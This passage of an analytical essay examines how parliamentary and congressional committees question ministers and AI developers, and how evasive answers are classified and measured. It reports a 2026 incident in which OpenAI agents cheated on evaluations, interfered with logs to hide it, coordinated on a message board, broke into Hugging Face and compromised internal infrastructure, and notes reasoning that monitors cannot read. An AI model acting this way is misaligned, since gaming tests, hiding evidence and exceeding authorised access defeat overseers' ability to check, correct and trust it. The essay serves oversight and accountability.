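In a letter dated the same day as Hawley's, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) also challenged OpenAI over limits on the outside review by METR and Redwood Research. Citing *The New York Times*, it wrote that the reviewers could see a single week of data. A week earlier, Casar had written that they could investigate the eighteen days from 26 June to 13 July and had six days of supervised access. The single week might come from confusing the six days of access with the period the data covered, or the limits might have differed by type of data. A shared technical office could have asked METR for the dates before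 either letter went out.

Onwurah's committee asked Narayan what the incident implied for Britain's AI safety framework, whether reporting requirements were adequate, what the government had discussed with developers, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. McDonald answered the ARIA questions on the day of the deadline and wrote that the minister for AI would respond separately on AI safety. That response does not appear to have been published by early December. Narayan's statement to the House on 7 September addressed some of the same issues. He conceded there that the incidents had happened because developers were running capable models "without sufficiently robust controls", but did not assess any developer's evaluations.

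McDonald's reply on ARIA was much more specific. He gave the date when officials learned of Clifford's plans, described their assessment, and listed five conditions on Clifford's remaining time as chair. Onwurah had asked about a named person, a particular decision and the assessment behind it, so a vague reply would have stood out. But the government also had every fact it needed, and Clifford's resignation had made it easier to be candid, so the drafting of the questions can explain only part of the difference. Onwurah had also asked in what circumstances a conflict would be too serious to manage, and McDonald did not answer that directly.

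### Redrafting the question about confidence

Onwurah asked Narayan "what confidence does the government have" that developers' evaluations before deployment are "sufficiently robust". Narayan could truthfully answer "considerable confidence" without naming a developer, a test or a standard, so nobody could check his answer. "Before deployment" might also exclude IM1, since OpenAI never planned to deploy it. The question combines two separate problems: whether an evaluation measures a model's dangers accurately, and whether the developer can run it without the model escaping. OpenAI failed to prevent an escape in July.

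Lawyers have long experience of closing such gaps. The Office of the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), addressed to OpenAI in August, is a useful model. It defines the intrusion using two published accounts as they stood on particular dates, so later edits cannot change the question. If OpenAI does not know an answer, it must name who does. If it has no relevant documents, it must say so, and if it withholds one as legally privileged, it must give the date, author, recipients and grounds.

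The subpoena also has faults that a committee should not copy. It demands "all Documents relating to" the intrusion and defines "relating to" so broadly that OpenAI could dispute the burden of complying for months or send too many documents to read. One instruction allows OpenAI to redact privileged passages, while another forbids masking any part of any document.

A redraft of Onwurah's question might begin with definitions. "Developer" means OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. "Model" means any version of a model, including one that only its developer uses. "Evaluation" means a test of a model's dangerous capabilities or of whether it stays within its instructions and permissions. "Incident" means an event in training, testing or use in which a model reached a system, network or credential without its operator's authorisation, or evaded or disabled monitoring. All the questions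 cover 1 January to 31 August 2026 unless they give another date. The committee would then ask:

1. Which models from each developer did the AI Security Institute test? For each, give the version, the dates of the test, and the date of public release or "unreleased".
2. In each of those tests, which safeguards were off or reduced, did the model have internet access, and could the institute read the model's reasoning?
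3. How many reports of its own evaluations did each developer give the government? List each by title, date and model version, and mark it "complete" or "redacted". How many reports did the government request and not receive?
4. What written standard did the government use on 4 September 2026 to judge whether a developer's evaluation was good enough? Give its title and date, and enclose a copy.
5. In how many cases did the government judge an evaluation, or the security around it, to be inadequate? For each, state when it told the developer, what the developer changed, and whether the developer went on to use or release the model.
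6. How many incidents did each developer report to the government? For each, give the dates of the incident, its discovery and the report. How many other incidents did the government learn about from someone else?
7. What is the title and date of the latest advice to ministers, up to 4 September 2026, on whether developers' evaluations are adequate? Enclose a copy.
8. What does the government not know about these evaluations that it would need to know to judge them?

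The letter would end by requiring the minister to answer every part with the information, with "none", with "not held" and the name of whoever holds it, or with "refused, because" and a specific reason. If the minister refused to provide a document, he would still have to give its title and date.

These questions make it much harder to pass off a bare assurance as an answer. If Narayan answered "none" to question 4, the committee would know that his confidence did not rest on any written standard. Repeated "not held" replies to question 3 would suggest that he was relying on the companies' word. Members could ask each developer the same questions about numbers and dates, follow up any mismatch, and ask everyone again in six months. It also matters that the questions separate tests before release from tests after it. Parallel Parliament records that in October 2025 the government told a member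 the institute had tested "over 30 models" since its creation, and a total like that could consist mostly of tests done too late to affect a release.

The redraft has drawbacks, however. A count of evaluations doesn't show how carefully they were done. Officials would need much longer to answer the redraft than the original, and ministers would probably refuse to answer question 7, since governments rarely release advice. Developers report incidents to the British government voluntarily, so they might report fewer if they expected a committee to publish the numbers. The committee could offer to receive the figures for each company in confidence and publish only the totals.

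The definition of an incident would also have excluded the earliest warning. OpenAI's agents began posting on their improvised message board on 12 May, two weeks before they reached the internet. The board ran on OpenAI's own systems, so a developer might reasonably decide that the agents had not yet reached anything off limits. Adding "unauthorised communication between agents" would fix this case, but the next failure may be one that nobody has thought to list. Only question 8 gives the minister a chance to mention such a failure, as Onwurah's original wording did. She could keep her question and ask it last, after he had committed himself on the facts.

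If the government is likely to answer only a few questions, the committee should start with 4 and 6. Ministers would struggle to claim that their own standard is commercially secret, and the number of incident reports would show whether voluntary reporting works at all.

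## Questioning witnesses in a hearing

The redraft of Onwurah's question has four definitions and eight parts, far too much to read aloud to a witness. A member at a hearing has to ask her question in a sentence or two and decide on the spot whether the answer is good enough, but she can follow up immediately. How well this works depends largely on the chair's decisions weeks earlier about which witnesses to call, in what order, and how long the member can question them.

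### Whom to call, and in what order

In the largest study of witness choice, *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2022), Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You assembled records of 74,082 congressional hearings held between 1960 and 2018, with 755,540 witnesses. They found that witnesses from research organisations tended to supply a lot of analytical information, but that partisan considerations affect how much committees turn to outsiders and which outsiders they choose.

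Party control also seems to affect how often officials appear. Reynolds and Maehr (2023), in *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*, counted witnesses at House hearings that examined the executive. In 2019 and 2020, when Democrats ran the House and Trump was president, 43 per cent of witnesses came from federal agencies. The figure rose to 51 per cent in the next two years, when Democrats held both the House and the presidency. This may be because a majority with a real chance of legislating wants officials' expertise, or because several of Trump's officials had refused to appear. Two Congresses are too few to separate these explanations. The count also leaves out hearings aimed at private companies, so it doesn't bear directly on AI developers.

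A measure of analytical content shows how a witness argues, but a committee on frontier AI also needs to know what the witness has seen. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk as the three people who worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face incident. METR's president, Chris Painter, was its witness at the Senate hearing in September. He could explain what the three had found, but one of them would have been better able to say which records they asked for and did not get.

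The chair also has to decide whether critics or the respondent should speak first. If the critics go first, members can put specific claims to the respondent, who then finds it harder to give a general speech about safety. If the respondent goes first, it has to commit itself to an account before it knows what the critics will say. If a developer has already committed itself by publishing a detailed report, the critics can usually go first. If it has published nothing, the committee might do better to hear it first and recall it after the other witnesses.

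### Oaths and private sessions

An oath makes more legal difference in Britain than in the United States, where lying to an official congressional inquiry can be a crime even without one. An unsworn witness who misleads a Commons committee risks only a finding of contempt, but a sworn witness can in principle be prosecuted for perjury. Committees rarely require oaths, but the Public Accounts Committee put the tax authority's chief lawyer on oath in 2011 during a session about a settlement with Goldman Sachs, and Boris Johnson took an oath before the Committee of Privileges in 2023.

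An oath does little to prevent incomplete answers, or to stop a policy executive from repeating engineers' mistakes in good faith. Oaths would be better used for a few factual statements from people with first-hand knowledge, such as testimony from the employee who first saw an alert about when they saw it.

A private session removes the main excuse for withholding technical detail and gives members less reason to perform for an audience. The House committee on the January 6 attack interviewed more than 1,000 people, mostly in private, and played recorded excerpts at its public hearings. Members therefore knew most of the answers before those hearings. An AI committee could question engineers privately about logs and weaknesses, then ask an executive in public to defend the company's decisions. The committee would have to settle beforehand which facts it could repeat publicly. Otherwise,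 the company could use the private session to keep embarrassing facts secret.

### Short turns and trained counsel

Many members use their time to make speeches. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), Park studied transcripts of 12,820 House committee hearings from 1997 to 2016. She defined grandstanding as using a hearing to send a political message instead of seeking information. Crowd workers judged a sample of members' statements, and a statistical model trained on their judgements scored the rest.

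Park found that members with little power to legislate grandstanded more. These included members of the minority party when the other party controlled both Congress and the presidency, members of powerful committees who were not in the chair, and members of committees on subjects such as foreign affairs, where the president has most of the power. In later work she found that voters reward grandstanding, as House members who did more of it went on to win a larger share of the vote. A chair who asks colleagues to stop making speeches is therefore asking them to give up something that helps them win votes.

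Short turns make witnesses even harder to question. House rules normally give each member five minutes with a witness, and answers count against that time, so a long-winded witness can use up most of a turn. When the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg in April 2018, 44 senators had five minutes each. That allowed more than three and a half hours of questions, but hardly any opportunity to follow one through. Facebook later sent nearly 500 pages of written answers.

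House rules let a committee get round this by allowing selected members, or its staff, to question a witness for up to an hour in total, shared equally between the parties. In September 2019 Corey Lewandowski, Trump's former campaign manager, frustrated members of the House Judiciary Committee for hours. Barry Berke, a trial lawyer working for the Democrats, then had 30 minutes. He played a television interview Lewandowski had given and got him to admit that he had not been truthful in it.

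Hiring a lawyer to ask the questions achieves much less if the lawyer still has to work in short turns. In 2018 Republican senators had Rachel Mitchell, a prosecutor, question Christine Blasey Ford about her allegation of sexual assault against Brett Kavanaugh, a nominee to the Supreme Court. Mitchell had to question her in five-minute turns, alternating with Democratic senators, and remarked at the end that no study recommended doing it that way. Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison of questioning by lawyers and by legislators, so the case for using lawyers rests on examples like these.

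Select committees in the Commons have no standard five-minute limit on each member's questions. Members usually divide the subjects among themselves, so one person can stay with a line of questioning. The committees seldom use counsel, but Parliament allowed its commission on banking standards to do so in 2012, and barristers questioned bankers at some of its sessions. A barrister questioning witnesses about frontier AI would need a technical adviser at the hearing to catch ambiguous words such as "released".

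### The value of a public performance

Speeches and confrontation are sometimes useful. Reynolds and Maehr cite research finding that confrontational hearings can frame an issue and draw attention to it, and that more members attend them. Attendance matters because members who miss a hearing are unlikely to take up its subject later. A company may also think more carefully about an answer that its staff, customers and rivals will hear.

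A public session can also put a commitment on record, with a date. On 30 November 2026 Liam Byrne asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, how Britain would defend itself as AI advanced faster than its safeguards. Byrne published the transcript the same day in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham read from a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, in which the Institute stated that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of this speeding up development. Burnham promised to release the letter that afternoon, and the government did.

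Burnham had brought the letter with him and wanted to announce a new approach, so Byrne's question probably didn't force him to disclose it. But the session gave the government an occasion to publish, and it gave everyone else an official statement to quote back. Burnham would also find it hard to claim next year that nobody had told him. The promise named a specific document and a specific afternoon, so it was easier to check than a general assurance such as "We take safety extremely seriously."

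### The Senate hearing of 30 September 2026

Josh Hawley's subcommittee wanted to know how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Altman had declined to come. The witnesses sat on a single panel, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026). They were Painter; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Paul Ohm, a law professor; Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company; and Daniel Kokotajlo.

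Liu reports that Painter told senators in his testimony that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents during a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had worked out how to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. Painter described the break-in as an "offshoot" of this larger effort.

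Much of this was already public. METR had published its investigation five weeks earlier. On 28 August, *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) reported that 1,196 agents found the board, and described the cheating and the attempts to tamper with evidence. In September, InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) also reported the figure of roughly 700. Senators who had read these accounts could have used the hearing to ask about what was missing from them.

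They could have begun with the figures. Leech and Fraser wrote that OpenAI had run "tens of thousands" of instances in July, not 10,000. They also wrote that about 700 agents had used the board to discuss cheating, while Painter's 700 had helped to attack Hugging Face. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, said that about a thousand had attacked the company. These numbers might all be right if they cover different periods or different behaviour. Painter and Kokotajlo were on the same panel, and one question would probably have settled the difference between their figures, but neither Liu nor LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, mentions anyone asking it.

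The bigger gap was that nobody in the room could give a complete count of the other incidents. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many of them. Kokotajlo told senators that there had been several rogue groups of agents, and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. He said OpenAI had let METR examine only one incident, with six days on the premises, and compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. None of the witnesses could explain from first-hand knowledge why OpenAI's staff had let the evaluation continue after the alert in June.

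Outside researchers could therefore testify well about what the agents did, but not about what the company decided. They also had their own interests. Hobbhahn asked Congress to consider requiring developers to give qualified independent researchers the same access as employees, which would create a bigger role for organisations like his. METR needs developers' permission to see their records, so it has some reason to avoid offending them. These interests don't make the evidence wrong, but a committee should ask outside witnesses about their funding and access, just as it would ask a company about its profits.

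Two questions from Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, show how much the form of a question matters. He first asked, at some length, whether a government as controlling as China's would let AI agents run wild. This was a reasonable challenge to colleagues who feared that caution would give China the lead, but none of the witnesses Liu names was there as an expert on the Chinese government's intentions. He then asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways that people could not reliably read. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months," because the previous year researchers had already seen reasoning in an OpenAI model that was partly not in English and not fully understandable.

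Gallego then asked how anyone could monitor such systems. Hobbhahn admitted that researchers had no reliable technical solution. He said they could train other models to interpret the reasoning, but called that "a very brittle solution". With two short questions, Gallego learned that the problem already existed and that an expert did not know how to solve it. Party position is a poor guide to any single exchange, though Park's findings suggest that a Democrat in a Republican-controlled Senate would make more speeches, and perhaps there were some.

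Hawley himself came closer to advocating than questioning. He asked why the law shouldn't just make companies pay for the damage their systems cause, and he rejected the industry's wish to be exempt from antitrust law. That week, he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced plans for an AI Agent Accountability Act, with civil and criminal penalties for developers whose agents hack others. The hearing may still have helped them draft the bill. Ohm warned that criminal laws traditionally require proof of human intent, which is hard to apply to an autonomous system. He proposed strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for deaths and serious injuries. He also suggested letting victims of AI hacking sue under the existing federal computer-crime law.

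Some of the most practical evidence was about the security of water utilities rather than OpenAI or new liability legislation. Gaudette described a hacker's attack on a utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the hacker to the industrial network and rapidly tried thousands of passwords, but the attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He added that many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly. Senators could act on this evidence without waiting for Altman.

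### The Commons hearing of 13 October 2026

Two weeks later, the companies appeared before Byrne's committee. Members met in private for 45 minutes, then heard from the former insiders, the companies and the officials in turn. The next day the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that members had put the first panel's evidence to the companies immediately.

The first panel's strongest claims were about motives and culture. Kokotajlo told MPs that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's willingness to act responsibly, as he had told the Senate two weeks earlier. According to Koopman, Steven Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology "dangerous". This kind of evidence is hard to use against a policy executive, who can say that the company welcomes debate, because members have no document to show him. They could have pursued a claim that managers had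 refused to publish a named report much more easily.

Both legislatures also heard from Kokotajlo, so the two sessions do not independently confirm each other. He left OpenAI in 2024 and knew about the summer's incidents mostly from the same reports as everyone else. The committee had apparently looked for someone with more recent experience. Koopman (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*, reported in September that the committee had invited Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, but he was not on the announced witness list. Current employees would know more, though the committee's November report lists weak whistleblower protection among the gaps in British law.

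The link between the second and third panels was probably more useful than the one between the first and second. Members asked the companies how they worked with the AI Security Institute, and the institute's director appeared straight afterwards. Both sides knew the current arrangements first-hand, so the director could easily have corrected a wrong answer from the companies. But the director had a reason to be tactful, because the institute depends on the companies' cooperation.

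The companies' witnesses suited the questions the committee had published three weeks earlier. One question was whether independent testing before release should be compulsory or developers should decide for themselves when a model needed it. Another was how to prevent competition from causing a race to the bottom in safety. A head of policy can answer both without having seen a test result. To get engineers, the committee would have had to publish questions that only engineers could answer, such as what happened during a particular evaluation.

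Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith, its head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. As a member of the House of Lords, he is one of the few people in Britain whom a Commons committee cannot order to attend. He came voluntarily in October, but if he had refused to return, the committee would have had to ask Anthropic for someone else or order another of its British staff to appear.

The main weakness was the lack of time. Four companies answering three broad questions in an hour have five minutes for each answer, including the question. Eleven members sharing the hour would have had less than six minutes each, about the same as in a congressional hearing, but with four witnesses to question. The committee could have heard two companies at a time, or asked for written answers to the published questions and used the whole hour for follow-up questions.

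The session mostly produced a record of positions. Byrne reported "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". He wants new rules, so he may have given the disagreement more weight than it deserved, but it is useful to know that the developers have no common position, because a government can no longer treat the industry's view as a single objection to legislation. The officials' admission that ministers were still undecided was more important, but members might have got it just as easily if the panels had appeared in a different order.

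The order of the panels also had drawbacks. Koopman's story for *City AM* went online at 3.49 pm, eleven minutes before the companies' hour was due to end, and it led with Kokotajlo's warning that the industry's tolerance of risk was "catastrophically high". Critics who speak first tend to get the headline, and few people may hear a company's good answer an hour later. The former insiders also had no chance to dispute what the companies said after them. A committee can easily deal with this by asking the first panel to send written comments within a week and publishing them beside the transcript.

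### Altman before the Senate in May 2023

Three years earlier, on 16 May 2023, Altman had testified willingly before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus. Senators asked about jobs, elections, copyright and the risk of serious harm, and John Kennedy, a Republican, asked each witness for specific reforms. Altman proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke their licences, safety standards that included tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent audits. Richard Durbin, a Democrat, marvelled that a large company was pleading for regulation.

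That September, Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session, and Hawley, then its senior Republican, published a framework for legislation that included licensing. Congress did not pass it. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". LaCasse reports that by the autumn of 2026 the heads of several leading developers were signing voluntary testing commitments at the White House.

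People can tell that Altman changed his mind because the 2023 hearing left a public record of what he had once supported. But senators had mostly asked him for opinions and forecasts, which he could give freely because there was nothing to check them against. In September 2026, without his testimony, they learned far more about what had happened inside OpenAI. They could do this only because OpenAI had let METR in for six days.

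## Recognising and measuring evasive answers

Researchers who study evasion have more time to judge a reply than a member at a hearing does, but they still have to decide what counts as an answer. Suppose the AI Security Institute tested a model on 20 May and found two serious problems, and the developer fixed only one before releasing the model on 1 June. A member then asks a minister whether the institute tested the model before its release, and whether it found any serious problems.

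| Type of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Full | Yes, on 20 May. It found two serious problems, and the developer fixed one before release. |
| Partial | Yes, on 20 May. |
| Open refusal | I will not discuss tests of individual models, because that could help attackers. |
| Evasive | The institute works closely with developers, and its testing programme leads the world. |
| True but misleading | Yes, and the developer fixed a serious problem before release. |
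| False | Yes, and it found no serious problems. |

A reader can recognise partial answers, refusals and evasions from the question and reply alone. But misleading and false replies look like full answers, so a legislator needs other evidence, such as a test report, to expose them. Most studies of evasion examine only the wording of replies, so they cannot distinguish a confident lie from a good answer.

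### How politicians avoid answering

In *How Not to Answer Questions in Political Interviews* (1993), Peter Bull and Kate Mayer studied eight televised interviews with Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock from the 1987 British election campaign. They identified 30 ways of not replying and grouped them into 11 categories. A politician can ignore the question, acknowledge it without answering, question it, attack it, attack the interviewer, decline to answer, make a political point, give an incomplete answer, repeat an earlier answer, claim to have answered already, or apologise. Most of these responses also appeared in the summer of 2026. For example, OpenAI's spokesman responded to two senators by pointing to a report the company had already published, in effect claiming to have answered already.

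Parameswary Rasiah (2010) adapted this work to parliament, using exchanges about Iraq from the Australian House of Representatives in early 2003. Rasiah separated direct answers from indirect ones, with an intermediate category for replies that deal with only part of a question, and graded evasions by degree. Rasiah also recorded whether each evasion was overt or covert, and how the minister shifted the agenda. The distinction between overt and covert evasion is probably the most useful part for a committee. Members notice when a minister declines to answer, so they know to ask again or go elsewhere, but a minister who changes the subject smoothly may leave them thinking that they have what they need.

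*SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) cites Bull's finding that politicians gave explicit replies to 39 to 46 per cent of questions in televised interviews, compared with 70 to 89 per cent for non-politicians. The comparison is a little unfair, because Bull's non-politicians included Diana, Princess of Wales, and Monica Lewinsky, who had agreed to interviews to tell their own stories. Rates are even lower at Prime Minister's Questions, where Bull and Will Strawson (2019) found that Theresa May replied explicitly to only about 11 per cent of Jeremy Corbyn's questions.

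A low reply rate shows that the questioner did not get the information, but it does not measure how badly the politician behaved. In Bull and Mayer's typology, attacking a question counts as a non-reply even if the question deserved it. A leader of the opposition also asks many questions that no prime minister could answer directly without accepting an insult.

### Why listeners miss a change of subject

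In *The Artful Dodger* (2011), Todd Rogers and Michael Norton tested how well people notice covert evasion. They showed viewers a mock political debate that differed only in the question, which was about health care for some viewers, illegal drug use for others and terrorism for the rest. The speaker always gave the same answer about health care. Viewers were quite likely to notice the evasion after the terrorism question, but often missed it after the question about drugs, a subject closer to health care. Those who missed it did not think less of the speaker.

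Rogers and Norton argue that listeners miss evasions because they are usually deciding whether they like and trust a speaker, not whether he is answering the question. They found that viewers caught more evasions when told beforehand to judge the relevance of the answers, and when the text of the question stayed on screen during the reply. Viewers also gave better ratings to a speaker who fluently answered a similar but wrong question than to one who answered the right question haltingly.

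The experiments used short clips of an unfamiliar speaker. Committee members have far more reason than those viewers to care whether a witness has answered, but they are also thinking about their next question and how much time is left. A committee could copy the experiment's remedy by displaying each question in the room until the witness has finished. It could also ask an adviser to check each answer against the exact wording of the question and pass the chair a note when part of it goes unanswered. Both ideas would cost very little, but nobody seems to have tested either in a real hearing.

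### Scoring 58,343 exchanges

Classifying answers by hand is slow, so most studies cover only a few interviews or sessions. In *Measuring the Quality of Answers in Political Q&As with Large Language Models*, Alvarez and Morrier (2024) had a language model score the answers. They collected 58,343 exchanges from 2006 to 2021 in Question Period, the 45 minutes of each sitting day when members of the Canadian House of Commons question the government. Each question and each answer can last at most 35 seconds.

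Alvarez and Morrier judge an answer by how easily a model can recognise it from the question. A reader given one question and a large set of ministers' answers could probably pick out the real reply if the minister had dealt with the question in detail. If he had recited a few lines about the government's achievements, the reply would fit hundreds of other questions just as well.

The model turns each question and each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which represents its meaning as a direction in space. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar the texts are. The cosine is 1 if the embeddings point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

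In training, the model received eight questions at a time with their eight answers. For each question, it calculated the probability that each answer was the real one. If s₁ is the question's similarity to its real answer and s₂ to s₈ are its similarities to the other seven, the probability of the real answer is

P = exp(αs₁) / [exp(αs₁) + exp(αs₂) + … + exp(αs₈)]

where α is a fixed number that controls how much differences in similarity matter. Suppose that α is 10, the real answer has a similarity of 0.6, and each of the others has 0.3. Then P is about 0.74. If all eight similarities were equal, P would be 1/8, no better than a guess. Training adjusts the model to make P larger, which brings the embeddings of real pairs closer together and moves the wrong pairs apart.

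Alvarez and Morrier started with a model already trained on 215 million pairs of questions and answers from online forums. They trained it further on 5 per cent of the Canadian exchanges to adapt it to the way ministers talk, and used another 1 per cent to choose the settings. They then scored the remaining 54,914 exchanges, measuring the quality of each answer by its similarity to the question. No human had to label any answers to train the model.

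The model could learn the evasions themselves. If ministers always responded to questions about ethics by talking about jobs, the model might treat jobs as a relevant answer. Alvarez and Morrier think this is unlikely to matter much, because few of the training examples were evasions and an evasion that anyone could predict from the question would be a poor one. They also repeated the analysis without the Canadian training and found similar patterns.

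### Better answers for friends

The average similarity was 0.54, far above the average for questions paired with random answers. When choosing from all the answers, the model ranked the real one in its top ten for about 26 per cent of questions, compared with 0.02 per cent by chance. Ministers were therefore usually at least talking about the subject. Alvarez and Morrier also conclude that Question Period lets members obtain insightful answers, but this goes further than their evidence because a relevant reply may contain nothing new.

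Members of the governing party got by far the most relevant answers. They asked about 7 per cent of the questions, and ministers' aides had often arranged these in advance. Smaller opposition parties generally got more relevant answers than the largest one, the official opposition. The New Democratic Party lost its advantage over the Liberals when it became the official opposition in 2011. It later got much more relevant answers from the Liberal governments of 2015 to 2021, which were closer to it ideologically and, from 2019, relied on its votes to survive.

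Alvarez and Morrier also expected minority governments to give more relevant answers, because they need the opposition's support, but the evidence was mixed. The Liberals' answers became more relevant after they lost their majority, though the pandemic may have been responsible. The Conservatives' answers were more relevant when they had a majority.

The parties asked different questions, so party differences do not show that ministers treated the same questions differently. The same problem affects the results by topic in the supplement to Alvarez and Morrier (2025). Under both Conservative and Liberal governments, ministers gave some of their least relevant answers to questions about their own conduct. Answers about government ethics averaged 0.39 under the Conservatives, and answers about a scandal involving the attorney general averaged 0.41 under the Liberals. Conservative answers about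 Ebola and Liberal answers about rail safety averaged about 0.7. Questions about scandals tend to contain accusations, which makes them both harder to answer directly and more tempting to avoid.

If hearings on frontier AI follow the same pattern, committees should expect more relevant answers about what models can do than about why managers ignored a warning. Nobody has yet scored AI developers' answers in this way.

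### Relevance is not truth

To validate the measure, Alvarez and Morrier classified 500 randomly chosen exchanges by hand.

| Category | Number of answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Full reply | 117 | 0.63 |
| Intermediate reply | 194 | 0.55 |
| Non-reply | 189 | 0.43 |

The category averages are in the right order, and the differences between them are statistically significant. But scores vary widely within each category. If the scores in each category roughly follow a bell curve, with the spread implied by the full set of scores, a randomly chosen full reply would score higher than a randomly chosen non-reply only about four times in five. This is good enough for comparing parties over thousands of exchanges, but it would be unfair to accuse a particular minister of evasion based on one low score.

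The extreme cases illustrate the problem. The highest score, 0.95, went to an exchange in which a government member said that injured veterans might receive $4,000 to $6,000 a month and asked for an update on their benefits. The parliamentary secretary thanked him and repeated the figures. One of the five lowest scores went to an exchange in which a finance minister was accused of paying a friend $200,000 for a 20-page speech. He replied that two people had worked for several months on policy and communications, and that the member had not read the published documents. Alvarez and Morrier describe this reply as generic talking points, but the minister disputed the main allegation, and a member could have checked what he said, which is not true of many relevant answers.

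The relevance score also doesn't measure whether an answer is true. If the institute tested a model on 20 June, a minister who tells the House it was 20 May will get almost the same score as one who gives the correct date. Alvarez and Morrier accept that relevance is only a necessary condition for a good answer, and they list accuracy among the things their measure leaves out. Relevance as they measure it may not even be necessary, because a bare "no" can answer a question completely while having little in common with its wording. They removed the shortest texts from their data, so their results don't show how the model would score such replies.

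### Teaching models to label evasions

A newer approach uses language models to categorise each reply, as Bull and Mayer did by hand. Thomas and colleagues organised a 2026 competition on this for SemEval, an annual series of contests in the automatic analysis of language. It used CLARITY, a dataset of about 3,750 questions and answers from 287 White House interviews with four presidents between 2006 and 2023. ChatGPT split multi-part questions into single ones, and people checked the results. CLARITY has three levels of clarity and nine more specific labels. The examples here are invented replies to the question "Which dangerous capabilities did you test the model for?"

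| Level of clarity | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | Hacking, biological weapons and self-copying. |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | We ran the same tests as on our last model. |
| Ambivalent | General | We test for a wide range of risks. |
| Ambivalent | Partial | Hacking, among others. |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | Testing matters, and our competitors publish far too little about theirs. |
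| Ambivalent | Dodging | This model will help doctors to find cancers earlier. |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | I can't discuss that in public. |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | I don't know. |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | Do you mean the public version? |

In the training data, presidents gave clear replies to 31 per cent of questions and openly failed to answer 10 per cent, according to *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026). Their replies to the other 59 per cent were ambivalent, but not necessarily evasive, because an implicit reply can give a listener everything she needs.

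Three trained annotators labelled 317 of the exchanges separately so that the organisers could check how well they agreed. The usual measure, kappa, is 0 if people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.64 for the three levels of clarity and 0.48 for the nine labels. If the levels were as common in this sample as in the training data, two annotators agreed on the level about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent by chance. They almost never confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply. Most disagreements were about whether a reply was ambivalent, and the labels General and Implicit were especially hard to tell apart.

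Competitors received a macro-F1 score, which is the average of a system's F1 scores across categories. F1 combines the share of the system's labels for a category that were correct with the share of that category's true cases that it found. A system that labelled every reply ambivalent would be right about 59 per cent of the time on the training data, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.25.

The winning system scored 0.89 on clarity. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports a median score of 0.72. The winner prompted a large language model to choose one of the nine labels, then looked up that label's level of clarity. This seems to have worked better than asking directly whether a reply was clear. The best score on the nine labels themselves was 0.68, no better than a system the organisers had built before the contest.

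General-purpose models do reasonably well without much help. In *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 on clarity and 0.50 on the nine labels without seeing any examples. In *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), a group of language models given examples in the prompt reached 0.80 and 0.59. Stronger models released since then would probably do better, at least on clarity. There may be less to gain on the nine labels, because trained people often disagree about them, which makes it unclear what a perfect score would mean.

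The scoring was also generous. When annotators disagreed about a reply, the system got credit for matching any of their labels. The winner's score of 0.89 therefore does not show that it judged clarity better than people do. The interviews also differ from a legislature's usual material, because the presidents mostly spoke without a script, while civil servants draft ministers' written answers.

A committee could still use such a system to choose which replies a person should read first, but it should expect the system to miss some evasions. Before its final correction step, the CSE-UOI system, which came joint second on clarity, missed about a quarter of the ambivalent replies in the contest's final test. A person should therefore also read a random sample of the replies that the system labels as clear.

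### A reply from the Foreign Office

On 30 November 2026 David Reed, a Conservative MP, tabled written question 48006. He asked whether the Foreign Secretary had discussed with his US counterparts (a) Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, and (b) proposals to let the US government temporarily halt the development of advanced AI on safety grounds. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, answered on 3 December. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) contains the whole exchange. This table paraphrases the seven sentences of Elmore's reply in order.

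| Elmore's statement | Does it answer (a) or (b)? |
|---|---|
| The UK regularly engages with the US on AI, including the risks of frontier models. | Neither. It confirms contact on AI in general. |
| G7 foreign ministers discussed AI on 9–10 November, including safety risks and governance. | Neither, though it names a meeting where both subjects could have come up. |
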